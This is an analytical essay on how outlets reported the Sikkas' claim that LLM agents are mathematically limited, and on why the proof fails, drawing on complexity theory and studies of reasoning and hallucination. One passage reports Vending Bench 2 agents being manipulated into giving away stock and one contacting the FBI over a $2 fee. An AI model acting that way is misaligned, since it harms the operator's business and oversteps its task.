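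Kay came closest to giving an opinion. He told Levy that the Sikkas' argument was "posed well enough to get comments from real computational theorists". This reminded Levy of Kay's remark in 1984 that the Macintosh was the first personal computer good enough to criticise. The comparison is apt because in both cases Kay was saying that something deserved criticism, without claiming that it would withstand it. He did not claim to be one of these theorists, and Levy quoted no comments from any. Kay then said that the mathematical question was beside the point. Borrowing from the media theorist Marshall McLuhan, he advised people to find out what was going on before asking whether it was right or wrong.

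Levy disclosed that Kay was friendly with Sikka, but not that Kay had sat on Vianai's first board of advisers or that Sikka and Sikka thank him in the paper for "valuable advice and criticism". Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton in 2019 that the board's members included his "friends and teachers and mentors". Kay and Sikka had also appeared together in a Goldman Sachs talk on innovation while Sikka was running Infosys.

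The acknowledgement is the more relevant omission, since it means that Kay had already advised the authors on the work and was not an outside reader. His comment to Levy was cautious and hardly promoted his friend's theorem. But it was the only comment on the quality of the argument from anyone other than an author, and readers could not tell from it whether a specialist would accept the proof.

### How Levy came upon the paper

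Levy did not say how he had found the preprint, and no account by him or either author has turned up elsewhere. He wrote that Kay was one of the people he had contacted to discuss it, which suggests that he already knew of the paper by then. Sikka and Sikka cite a June 2025 Wired podcast on AI agents, but that is not evidence that anyone at Wired knew their work.

A personal tip seems more likely than a chance discovery, because there was so little public discussion to lead Levy to the paper. The tip could have come from Vishal Sikka, from Vianai or from one of the people who had discussed the argument with the Sikkas. Levy may also have searched for research on the limits of agents. That week's news was the Davos meeting and the question of what had become of the year of the agent. Harmonic's result was 51 days old when the column appeared, and the paper was much older.

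## From Futurism and Gizmodo to other countries

Other outlets took up Levy's column almost at once. Gizmodo, an American technology site, published *AI Agents Are Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds* (2026) by the next morning, London time. A copy of the article on another website is timestamped 04:27 GMT on 24 January, or 11:27 p.m. on 23 January in New York. If that time is right, Gizmodo's article came out on the same day as Wired's in the US.

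Frank Landymore's article for Futurism, another American site, is undated. Landymore wrote that Wired had "recently featured" the paper, so his article came after Levy's column, but it may have come before or after Gizmodo's. The Futurism and Gizmodo articles both credit Wired and don't mention each other, so they probably drew on Levy's column independently.

### What Gizmodo and Futurism added

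Neither article contains a new interview. Gizmodo quoted the same claim from the paper as Levy had, but also explained that when a prompt calls for more computation than the model can perform, the model either fails to finish the task or gets it wrong. Levy had left this out, so the Gizmodo writer had probably looked at the paper. The writer also said the Sikkas needed "quite a bit of complicated math" to reach their conclusion, although their proof is two sentences long and most of the arithmetic in the paper is multiplication.

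Gizmodo then gave other reasons to doubt the industry's promises. One was a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers concluded that language models do not really reason, probably the same study that the Sikkas cite. Another was an argument by Benjamin Riley, founder of the company Cognitive Resonance, that the way language models work will keep them from ever being truly intelligent. Gizmodo also mentioned studies that had found models' creative work uninspiring, and closed by doubting Elon Musk's recent claim that AI would surpass human intelligence by the end of 2026. It called all this a "mounting body of evidence", but the items concern different things. How well a model writes stories, for example, does not show whether it has enough computation to multiply two enormous matrices.

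Gizmodo used none of Levy's quotations from Vishal Sikka. It left out his remark that agents could never be reliable and his later concession that other components could overcome the limits of a "pure LLM". It called the Sikkas "father and son researchers" without mentioning Vishal's career or company, and did not say whether other experts had reviewed the paper. It was inconsistent about the paper's age, calling it "a new study" but then saying that it "flew under the radar" when first published.

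Landymore relied much more on Levy's interview. He used Sikka's remark about reliability both under the headline and in the text, and put the concession about other components near the end. He also broadened one of Sikka's answers. Levy had asked only about nuclear power plants, but Landymore wrote that Sikka agreed people should forget about agents running the plants "and other strident promises" from AI's supporters.

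Most of what Landymore added came from a September 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, which Levy had also discussed. Landymore reported that the researchers expected models never to reach 100% accuracy, and he presented this as an admission that the technology has built-in limits. He then reported that they denied hallucinations were inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when unsure.

These two statements are compatible, because a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other ten is 90% accurate and has not invented anything. The OpenAI researchers were therefore not conceding the Sikkas' point. They were using "hallucination" in the everyday sense, and Landymore, like Levy, did not tell readers that the Sikkas define the word more broadly. He objected that hardly any popular chatbot declines to answer, and guessed that companies fear it would make their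 products less impressive, but he gave no figures.

He also wrote that some companies had replaced staff with agents and soon found that the agents could not do the work, "perhaps because they hallucinated so much". He did not name the companies in the text. Even if hallucinations caused such failures, the failures would be evidence about the agents of 2025 and would not show that the work exceeded the Sikkas' limit.

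### People who started from Gizmodo

Two months after Gizmodo's article appeared, Grace (2026) retold it in *AI and Hitting a Math Wall*, published on the technology blog ArnoldIT on 25 March. The post links the story to Gizmodo, quotes one of its paragraphs at length and does not mention Wired. It gives no date for Gizmodo's article or for the paper, which was by then more than eight months old.

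Grace's retelling changed the argument. Grace wrote that when a task goes beyond a language model's limits, "more complex models are needed." The Sikkas argue nearly the opposite, that a larger model would still fail once the task was large enough. Gizmodo had not explained this reasoning, so someone who relied on its article could easily think a better model would solve the problem. Grace also concluded that people would have to come up with new methods, which is closer to the Sikkas' closing remarks about composite systems.

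*Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI*, a post on the European Commission's online discussion platform, Futurium, also draws on Gizmodo's coverage. A user wrote it, and it is not a statement of Commission policy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work.) The writer argues that if agents cannot complete or check complex work on their own, full automation is the wrong goal, and people should review what the agents produce. The writer also wants a record of the human reasoning behind each decision, including the alternatives rejected, the risks accepted and who made the final judgement.

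The Futurium writer links to the English text as "the original Gizmodo article", which suggests that the writer had also seen another version. This may have been a translation, since Gizmodo has long had foreign editions that translate its American articles. The writer also says that the article discusses whether language models can verify their own output. The Sikkas make a claim about this in their abstract, but Gizmodo's English article does not mention it. The writer may have found it in a translation with added material, or may have read the abstract. The post does not name a translation, its language or its publisher, or give the date of Gizmodo's article.

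The recommendation does not depend on the theorem. An agent that makes occasional mistakes on simple work also needs someone to check it, and an organisation may want a named person to be accountable for a decision even when the agent is usually right. The theorem would matter more if organisations could use it to identify which tasks need checking, but the Sikkas did not estimate the complexity of ordinary office work.

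### Two other articles

At least two more articles on the paper seem to have appeared besides those in Wired, Gizmodo and Futurism. Briefly's *Keep it simple, stupid* is a digest of one of them, apparently from The Register, a British technology news site. The passages in the digest begin with IBM's definition of agentic AI and include a warning to "potential adopters" to be wary. They give the paper's full title and mark it as a PDF, as a writer linking directly to it would. They address people deciding whether to buy or install agents, a more practical audience than Gizmodo's or Futurism's.

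The date of that article is uncertain. If it appeared before 23 January, Wired was not the first news outlet to cover the paper, though Gizmodo and Landymore believed the paper had gone unnoticed until Levy wrote about it.

The other article is known only through AllMind's *New Research Claims AI Agents Are Mathematically Doomed to Fail*, an item in a news feed for investors. The item gives the paper's title and its mid-2025 release date, and mentions the "billions" that Google, OpenAI and dozens of start-ups had spent on agents. Gizmodo and Landymore give neither the title nor the date, so AllMind was probably summarising a different article.

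### Summaries and a video

AllMind's items appear to be machine-written. Each has a "market impact" score and a list of companies whose shares the news might affect. For the item on "doomed" agents, AllMind listed SAP, Infosys, Oracle and Google's parent company. Google develops agents, but the other three seem to be listed because of Vishal Sikka's career. He had left SAP and Infosys years earlier. AllMind warned of a risk to company valuations and scored the item's market impact at 0.25.

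AllMind gave the same score to its summary of Landymore's article, this time listing only SAP. It also altered Sikka's concession. Sikka had told Levy that components around a language model can "overcome" its limitations, and Landymore quoted him accurately. In AllMind's summary, such components can reduce the limitations but not fundamentally remove them, which is closer to the paper's wording.

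*The Computational Ceiling on LLMs* summarises a YouTube video called "They Lied to You About AI (This Study Proves It)". The video's maker discussed Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, so the video came after the first news reports. The video covered far more of the Sikkas' argument than Gizmodo or Futurism had, including the travelling salesperson problem, the time hierarchy theorem and the difficulty of checking an answer. Its maker had probably read the paper or a detailed summary.

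Still, some details changed. The summary gives "over two quintillion" possible routes through 20 cities, but the Sikkas' formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁶. The larger figure is the number of ways to order 20 cities, which counts every round trip 40 times, once for each of the 20 starting points in each of the two directions. The summary also says that a simple "hello" and a hard physics problem receive identical processing. In the Sikkas' paper, that is true only of prompts of the same length, and longer prompts receive more processing.

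According to the summary, the video claimed that passing part of a task to a calculator or another conventional program helps only up to a point, because the language model must still verify the output and is subject to the same limit when it does. The Sikkas do not make this argument about ordinary tools. It also assumes that someone has to repeat a calculation to trust the result. People rarely do that with a calculator, and an agent that passes a matrix multiplication to a well-tested program does not need to either.

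The video's maker cited Vending Bench 2 as evidence. In this test, by the company Andon Labs, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The summary gives Claude Opus 4.6's profit as about $8,000 and the human baseline as $63,000, and attributes the gap to the time hierarchy theorem. But the failures it describes are of a different kind. Agents gave away stock when someone manipulated them into it, and one contacted the FBI over a $2 bank fee, although it does not take an enormous number of steps to recognise that such a fee is not a matter for the FBI.

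The video ended with an argument unrelated to complexity. Its maker reasoned that if AGI were close, senior engineers would stay at the leading laboratories for the payoff instead of leaving to found riskier companies. But engineers may leave for many reasons, including that they believe they can earn more from the same progress elsewhere.

### The order of publication

The table lists the coverage in date order, with undated items at the end. "Immediate source" means the article or paper that the writer or software seems to have worked from.

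| Date | Item | Immediate source | New interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Levy's column in Wired | The paper | Vishal Sikka, Alan Kay, Tudor Achim, Himanshu Tyagi |
| 23 January, American time | Gizmodo | Wired, and probably the paper | None |
| After Wired's article, day unknown | Landymore in Futurism | Wired | None |
| February 2026 or later | Video described in *The Computational Ceiling on LLMs* | Probably the paper | None known |
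| 25 March 2026 | Grace on ArnoldIT | Gizmodo | None |
| Unknown | Article behind Briefly's digest, apparently from The Register | The paper | Uncertain |
| Unknown | AllMind's item on "doomed" agents | An unidentified article | None |
| After Futurism's article, day unknown | AllMind's summary of Landymore | Futurism | None |
| After Gizmodo's article, day unknown | *Human Checkpoints for Review and Judgment in the Age of AGI* on Futurium | Gizmodo, possibly also a translation or the paper | None |

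### Whether the story went viral

The few public measures of readers' response are small. The Lobsters thread had four points and one comment six days after Wired's article, and Grace's post shows no comments. Lobsters is a small forum, so its figures are a poor measure of the general public's interest. Wired, Gizmodo and Futurism have much larger audiences, and their articles may have reached many people, but they do not publish readership figures for those articles, so it is unclear whether the story went viral.

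The number of articles is not a good substitute. Several items in the table repeat an earlier one with little or no new information, and software probably produced some of them without anyone deciding that the paper was important. The website that copied Gizmodo's article in full kept the same headline. A search for that headline would find both versions, although only Gizmodo's reflects an editor's choice to cover the story.

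## How a claim came to be reported as proof

Sikka and Sikka wrote in their abstract that language models fail "beyond a certain complexity". Some weeks after the first news reports, a YouTube video about their paper was titled "They Lied to You About AI (This Study Proves It)". Levy, Landymore and the writer at Gizmodo had all hedged the claim when they introduced it, but most of the hedges disappeared in headlines and in retellings by people who had read only the articles.

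Wired's subheading said cautiously that a paper "suggests AI agents are mathematically doomed to fail", but it left out the complexity condition. It added that the industry disagrees. The subheading is preserved in Global Digital Times' *The Math on AI Agents Doesn’t Add Up*, a copy of the top of Levy's column. AllMind's item on "doomed" agents also has "doomed to fail" in its title, so the unidentified article behind it probably borrowed from Wired too.

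| Source | Headline or title | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Sikka and Sikka | *Hallucination Stations* | "beyond a certain complexity" |
| Levy in Wired | "The Math on AI Agents Doesn't Add Up" | "purports to mathematically show" |
| Gizmodo | "Poised to Hit a Mathematical Wall, Study Finds" | At the start, "claims to show mathematical proof"; at the end, "may be the proof you need" |
| Landymore in Futurism | "Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds" | "claims to mathematically prove"; "has not been peer reviewed" |
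| AllMind's summary of Landymore | Futurism's headline, unchanged | "non–peer-reviewed"; "asserts" |
| Grace | "AI and Hitting a Math Wall" | "about to hit a computational brick wall" |
| *The Computational Ceiling on LLMs* | "They Lied to You About AI (This Study Proves It)", the video's title | "architecturally impossible, not just unlikely" |

### "Claims" and "finds"

Gizmodo's and Futurism's headlines both end in "Finds", although both articles use "claims" in their openings. A journalist who writes that researchers "found" something vouches for it, while "claimed" leaves the responsibility with the researchers. The difference matters more for a theorem than for most research. Readers told that a study found coffee drinkers live longer know that the next study may disagree. A correct mathematical proof settles its question for good, so a reader who takes "mathematically incapable" at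 face value has no reason to wait for more evidence, even though a proof with a gap may establish nothing.

Editors often write headlines, so Landymore and the Gizmodo writer may not have chosen theirs. But the headline is the part of an article that other sites are most likely to reuse. AllMind put Futurism's headline above a more cautious summary.

Gizmodo's writer also hedged less as the article went on. It began with what the study "claims to show", but by the third paragraph the writer said that the study "does place a much lower ceiling" on the technology than AI companies admit. The last paragraph tells unconvinced readers that the study "may be the proof you need". That "may" expresses doubt about whether readers will be persuaded, but not about whether the proof is correct. Landymore repeated "claims" in a picture caption, but later wrote that "even the AI industry agrees" about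 fundamental limitations, as if the Sikkas had already established the ones they described.

### How much complexity is too much

Futurism's headline leaves out the complexity condition. Taken literally, it means that agents cannot do any useful work, though Levy described programming as a clear success for agents in the column that was Landymore's main source. Landymore included the condition in his first sentence, then added that the level of complexity was, "crucially, pretty low".

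The Sikkas do not say this. Landymore could have defended it with the Sikkas' example of listing strings, in which a short prompt can require an enormous amount of output. But in their matrix example, a model with d = 4,000 runs out of steps only when the task takes more than 64 billion multiplications, and few people would call that limit low.

AllMind wrote in its summary that the paper "asserts" that language models fail beyond a "relatively low complexity threshold", presenting Landymore's own comment as part of the Sikkas' claim.

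### A wall in the future

Gizmodo's "Poised to Hit" also changed the claim, by placing the limit in the future. The Sikkas describe a limit that already applies to every transformer, including the small Llama model they measured. Models could still improve rapidly for years at tasks below it. The Gizmodo writer presented the paper as an answer to the industry's bet on "infinite growth", which made it sound like a forecast that progress would soon stop, and Grace retold it as that forecast.

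The Gizmodo writer called the six-month-old preprint "a new study". This matters little for the theorem, because a proof does not go out of date. But the Sikkas' remarks about reasoning models were about o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and a reader in January 2026 might have assumed that the Sikkas had considered the latest agents.

### From language models to agents, and to AGI

The Wired, Gizmodo and Futurism headlines are all about AI agents. The Sikkas are partly responsible, since they included agents in Theorem 1. But if Vishal Sikka was right to tell Levy that other components can overcome the limits of a "pure LLM", Futurism's headline is wrong, because an agent can have such components.

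Levy and Landymore both reported this qualification. Landymore also noted that Sikka agreed on this point with people in the industry who think they can control hallucinations. Anyone who read the whole article carefully would have found a much weaker claim than the one in the headline.

The Gizmodo writer extended the limit to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The writer acknowledged that language models have uses and will improve, but counted the paper as evidence against Elon Musk's AGI forecast for the end of 2026. *The Computational Ceiling on LLMs* says the paper makes many predictions of imminent AGI "architecturally impossible". The Sikkas' examples cannot support this claim, because people cannot do those tasks unaided either.

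### Credentials in place of review

Landymore deserves credit for telling readers that the paper had not been peer reviewed, but in the same sentence he introduced Vishal Sikka as a former chief technology officer of SAP. He then wrote that Sikka "knows a thing or two about AI" and had studied under John McCarthy, who "literally founded the entire field". The summary of the YouTube video likewise begins with Sikka's time at Infosys, his board seats, his Stanford doctorate and his connection to McCarthy.

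These facts are a reason to read the paper, but they are weak evidence about whether a particular proof in complexity theory is correct. A complexity theorist could probably have assessed such a short proof quickly.

### What OpenAI's researchers said about hallucination

Both Landymore and the Gizmodo writer cited other research to support the Sikkas' paper. Landymore used *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), to argue that language models have limitations "baked into" their architecture. But Kalai and his colleagues write that their analysis does not depend on the transformer design, or even on next-word prediction, whereas the Sikkas' argument depends entirely on how much computation a transformer performs.

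Kalai and colleagues begin with base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns that such a model can learn, but birthdays do not. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

They connect such errors to the simpler task of telling valid statements from invalid ones, and prove that a base model's error rate is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements in that task. For facts without a pattern, they derive a more specific estimate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

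The proof applies to calibrated models, which are roughly those whose probabilities for statements match how often such statements are valid. The first stage of training tends to produce calibrated models, but later stages can change this. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". They point out that a program with a list of stored answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

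"Why Language Models Hallucinate" blames the persistence of hallucinations partly on how developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular tests it examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model could only gain by guessing. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. With t at 90%, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine. A model that is exactly 90% sure can then expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0 points from answering, the same as from declining.

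OpenAI's blog post on its paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows how much declining to answer can reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, the older o4-mini model declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, about a third as many errors as o4-mini.

In the same post, OpenAI states that accuracy will "never" reach 100%, which Landymore treated as an admission. OpenAI's reason is that some real-world questions have no answer that anyone could work out, a limit that would apply equally to a person or to a machine with a completely different design.

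Kalai and colleagues come closest to the Sikkas in a short passage on computational hardness. They accept that no program on a conventional computer can break the laws of complexity theory. Their example is a request to decrypt a coded message, which may take too much computation. But they count "I don't know" as a valid response. They would therefore agree with the Sikkas that a model cannot do some tasks, but not that it must give a false answer when asked to do them.

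OpenAI's paper also got a misleading headline. The German technology site heise titled its article on the paper "OpenAI Paper: Hallucinations apparently unavoidable", although OpenAI had listed the belief that hallucinations are unavoidable as a misconception. In the article itself, heise did report the proposal to give partial credit for unanswered questions.

### Which Apple paper Gizmodo meant

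In January 2026, the Gizmodo writer cited a paper that Apple researchers had published "last year", which must be *The Illusion of Thinking*, from June 2025. Apple researchers had also published a well-known paper on mathematical reasoning in 2024. In *AI's mathematical mirage*, an article for IBM, Brodsky described how most models in that study did much worse when familiar mathematics appeared in an unfamiliar form. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, on BLOG@CACM, Gary Marcus called the 2025 paper a "powerful followup" by many of the same people, though he also saw a weakness in its argument.

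In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on four kinds of puzzle whose size they could vary. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ−1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and ferrying pairs of people across a river without breaking a rule about who may be left together. A simulator checked every move.

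The researchers compared reasoning models with similar models that did not write out their reasoning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40. Giving the models a step-by-step method did not help. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left.

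This fits the Sikkas' doubts about reasoning models, and they cite the study. But the failures came far too early for their theorem to explain. Working out the next move in Tower of Hanoi takes far less computation than the Sikkas measured when a small Llama model processed a short prompt. The number of steps doesn't explain which puzzles were harder, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed at a river crossing that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data contained few examples of the larger river puzzles, and they warn against using computational complexity alone to judge how difficult a puzzle is for a model.

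The Gizmodo writer also overstated the study's conclusion by summarising it as a finding that language models do not really reason. Shojaee and colleagues wrote that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise, and that the puzzles in the study covered only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

### The dispute over the puzzles

The best-known objection came within days. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus model, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Apple's researchers had marked models as failing at an impossible task. Lawsen was right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those sizes in a revised version. Most of the models still failed the puzzle, since they had already collapsed at three pairs. A later study, *Limits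 of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), used only Tower of Hanoi to avoid the problem.

Lawsen also argued that the models had stopped because the lists of moves were so long, not because they could not reason. In one replication, a model wrote that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". This objection is weaker, because at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the models failed well before that. Stopping early also doesn't explain a wrong move at move 40. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a further test in which a reasoning model had to give only a few moves at a time, and its success rate still fell as the number of disks rose.

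Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, a list of at least 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen had run too few trials for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had ruled out tools to test whether a model could carry out the steps itself. The standard program is probably in the models' training data, so writing it may take little reasoning. But for someone who wants an agent to get a job done, a working program is as good as a list of moves, and usually better.

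In November 2025 another group showed that language models could also do the steps themselves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They called a language model separately for each move, giving it only the information needed for that move. They kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by a set number of votes, and they threw out answers with signs of confusion, such as the wrong format. They used relatively small models without special training in reasoning.

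Voting works because independent attempts rarely make the same mistake. Suppose a model gets a move right 99% of the time and always makes the same mistake when it is wrong. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the chance that the wrong answer gets four votes ahead first is (1/99)⁴ divided by 1 + (1/99)⁴, or about one in 96 million. Over a million moves, the chance of no mistakes is about 99%. Without voting, the same model would probably make a mistake within the first hundred moves.

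The researchers had to divide the task into moves beforehand, which is much harder for most real work than for a puzzle with known rules. Still, their result shows that the collapse Apple measured was not a fixed limit on what systems built from language models can do. Gizmodo cited Apple's study two months after this result appeared, without mentioning the result or Lawsen's objections.

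## Whether the proof holds

The Sikkas' proof does not establish Theorem 1. N²·d is an estimate of the computation a language model does to produce one token, but the theorem is about a whole response, which may contain thousands of tokens. By 2023, theorists who study transformers had worked out how much difference the extra tokens make and had found limits on what a model can do without them. Some of these limits are stricter than the Sikkas'.

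### One token and a whole answer

The main objection in the Lobsters thread came from the commenter hwayne, who wrote that the Sikkas confuse predicting the next token with producing the whole output. hwayne compared this to arguing that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work in each clock cycle. One cycle is far too short to sort a thousand names, but a processor runs billions of cycles a second and can use as many as the task needs.

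The Sikkas' own example of listing strings shows the problem. There are 1,024 strings of ten symbols when each symbol is A or B. If every symbol is one token, the list takes 10,240 tokens, and the model runs a separate forward pass for each. Each pass can be simple, because the model can list the strings in order and work out each one from the previous string alone.

For strings of 40 symbols, the list would fill about 44 trillion tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second would need about 14,000 years, so the Sikkas are right that it would fail. But it would fail because the answer is so long, and so would a person with a pen. The Sikkas say that a model also cannot work out how many such strings there are, but that question is much easier. The answer is 2 to the power of 40, or 1,099,511,627,776, which can be calculated without listing the strings.

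The Sikkas' best evidence for a fixed limit is their measurement of about 109 billion operations for any 17-token prompt to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, or about 6.4 billion operations per token. The model has about 3.2 billion parameters, the numbers set during training, and it uses each one roughly once per token, in one multiplication and one addition. That also comes to about 6.4 billion operations per token, so the reported total is almost exactly what the model needs to read the prompt and choose the first token of its reply. Neither the Sikkas nor hwayne did this calculation.

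One of the two prompts asked for a detailed explanation of renewable energy. A 500-token explanation would take at least another 3.2 trillion operations, about 30 times the total that the Sikkas reported. The number of operations is indeed the same for every 17-token prompt up to the first token of the reply, but after that it depends on how much the model writes.

### The reply about token budgets

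The Sikkas anticipated part of this objection. In their discussion of reasoning models, they argued that a single reasoning step may need more computation than one forward pass can provide. But the model can usually divide such a step into smaller ones. Instead of multiplying two 50-digit numbers in one pass, for example, it can multiply two digits at a time and carry.

Their other argument, that no model can write enough tokens for many complex tasks, is much better. Every real model has a maximum, and a list of the routes through 20 cities would exceed any of them. But this limit is far higher than the one in the theorem. The Llama model can handle 128,000 tokens at a time, and processing that many takes more than 800 trillion operations, at least 7,500 times the number that the Sikkas suggested as a bound on its "intelligence". The maximum depends on the hardware and the developer's choices,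 so it can rise from one model to the next. An agent can exceed it by saving its results and starting a new call, as Meyerson and colleagues did for each of their million moves in Tower of Hanoi.

Having enough tokens does not mean that a model will use them well. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) compared language models with ordinary programs written for the same tasks. The models succeeded less often on tasks that took the programs longer, and the programs were far more efficient. The models also tended to succeed less often when they reasoned for longer, which the paper treats as a sign that extra reasoning time is unlikely to overcome their weaknesses. These findings only partly support the Sikkas' doubts. Models probably reason for longer on harder problems, so this correlation could appear even if the extra reasoning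 helped every time. To find out whether it helps, researchers would have to vary the amount of reasoning on the same problems.

### The arithmetic of Theorem 1

Theorem 1 would be wrong as written even if the model had only N²·d operations for its whole response. The theorem covers every task of complexity O(n³) or higher in which n is smaller than the prompt length, N.

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and d = 3,072, the value for the Llama model, N²·d is about 3 billion. Since n is below 1,000, n³ is below 1 billion, so the model performs at least three times as many operations as an n³ task needs. For any prompt shorter than d, the model performs more operations than the task needs, because n³ is always smaller than N²·d. This check uses only the Sikkas' formula and does not appear in the paper or in hwayne's comment.

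The Sikkas' matrix example fails even with much longer prompts, which they could argue are fair to consider because big-O notation describes growth. Two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns contain two million numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least two million tokens. Multiplying them takes a billion steps by the schoolbook method, while N²·d is more than 10¹⁶. Larger matrices widen the gap, because the prompt length N grows with n² and N² therefore grows with n⁴, while the schoolbook method's steps grow with n³.

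A 30-token prompt could instead describe matrices with 10,000 rows by a rule, for example that each entry is the sum of its row number and column number. Then n (10,000) is larger than N (30), and Theorem 1 doesn't apply.

The n³ figure is for one method of multiplying matrices, which the Sikkas themselves call "naive". In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method whose number of steps grows roughly as n^2.81, and others have since found methods with still slower growth. The Sikkas need the minimum number of steps for the task, and nobody knows that minimum for matrix multiplication.

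The time hierarchy theorem can't fill this gap. It proves that some problems need more than a given amount of time, but not that multiplying matrices or planning a delivery route is one of them. Someone has to prove that separately for each task, and such proofs are notoriously hard to find. The proof is easy for tasks with enormous output, such as listing all strings of length 40, because just writing the answer takes more than the given time.

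### Solving and checking

hwayne's other objection was that the Sikkas confuse the time it takes to solve a problem with the time it takes to check a solution. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. For a large family of problems called NP, which includes many scheduling and packing puzzles, a proposed solution is quick to check even though nobody knows a quick way to find one.

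Matrix multiplication is an exception to the Sikkas' argument that an agent checking another agent's n³ task would in general also need at least n³ steps. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds showed how to check a matrix product with far fewer. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by the second matrix and then by the first, and compares the result with the claimed product multiplied by the same column. This takes about 3n² multiplications. A wrong product has at most a one-in-two chance of passing each round, so after 20 rounds the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 rounds take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for redoing the work.

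The travelling salesperson problem is a better example for the Sikkas. It is easy to check that a route is shorter than 1,000 km, but nobody knows a method that can quickly confirm, for every map, that a route is the shortest. hwayne's objection does not apply to this case, and the Sikkas are right that checking here is hard in general.

The Sikkas exaggerate how hard it is to check that a route is the shortest. They count 10¹⁷ routes for 20 cities, assuming that the checker compares complete routes one at a time. In 1962, Michael Held and Richard Karp published an exact method that builds the best route through a group of cities from the best routes through smaller groups. It takes roughly n²·2ⁿ steps, or about 420 million for 20 cities. A prompt giving all 190 distances might have 1,000 tokens, for which the Sikkas' formula allows 3 billion operations, so their example falls within their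 own limit. With 40 cities, the method takes nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, which is far above the limit even for the longer prompt.

Many jobs don't require this kind of check. A dispatcher usually wants a route that is short enough and reaches every customer on time, and a simple program can confirm both.

### What earlier theory had shown

The Sikkas do not cite the research that bears most directly on their question. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied transformers that write a series of intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before answering. They found that how much such a transformer can compute depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the length of the input.

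| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What an idealised transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in a small class called TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| About n | All tasks that require tracking a fixed number of states, such as the order of five cups during a shuffle |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of n |

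The first row gives a stricter limit than the Sikkas'. Suppose a prompt lists the one-way streets of a town and asks whether a driver can get from the station to the harbour. An ordinary program follows the streets outward from the station and takes a number of steps roughly proportional to the map's size. A transformer that answers immediately performs far more operations than that, yet theorists believe it must fail on some maps. They can prove this only by assuming that certain classes of problems differ, which most experts believe but nobody has proved.

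So N²·d is the wrong measure even for a single forward pass, because the model does most of its operations in parallel and runs only a fixed number of layers in sequence. A thousand clerks can add a thousand pairs of numbers at once, but they can't speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the result of the one before.

Intermediate tokens let the model carry out a computation one step at a time. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a tape, by generating one token for each of the machine's steps. The tokens record what the machine has done, so the model can work out what is on a given part of the tape by using attention to find the relevant earlier token.

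The last row of the table contradicts Theorem 1. Multiplying matrices and finding shortest paths between all pairs of points both take a number of steps bounded by a power of n, so an idealised transformer can do both if it writes enough tokens. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reached a similar conclusion for models that store numbers with limited precision.

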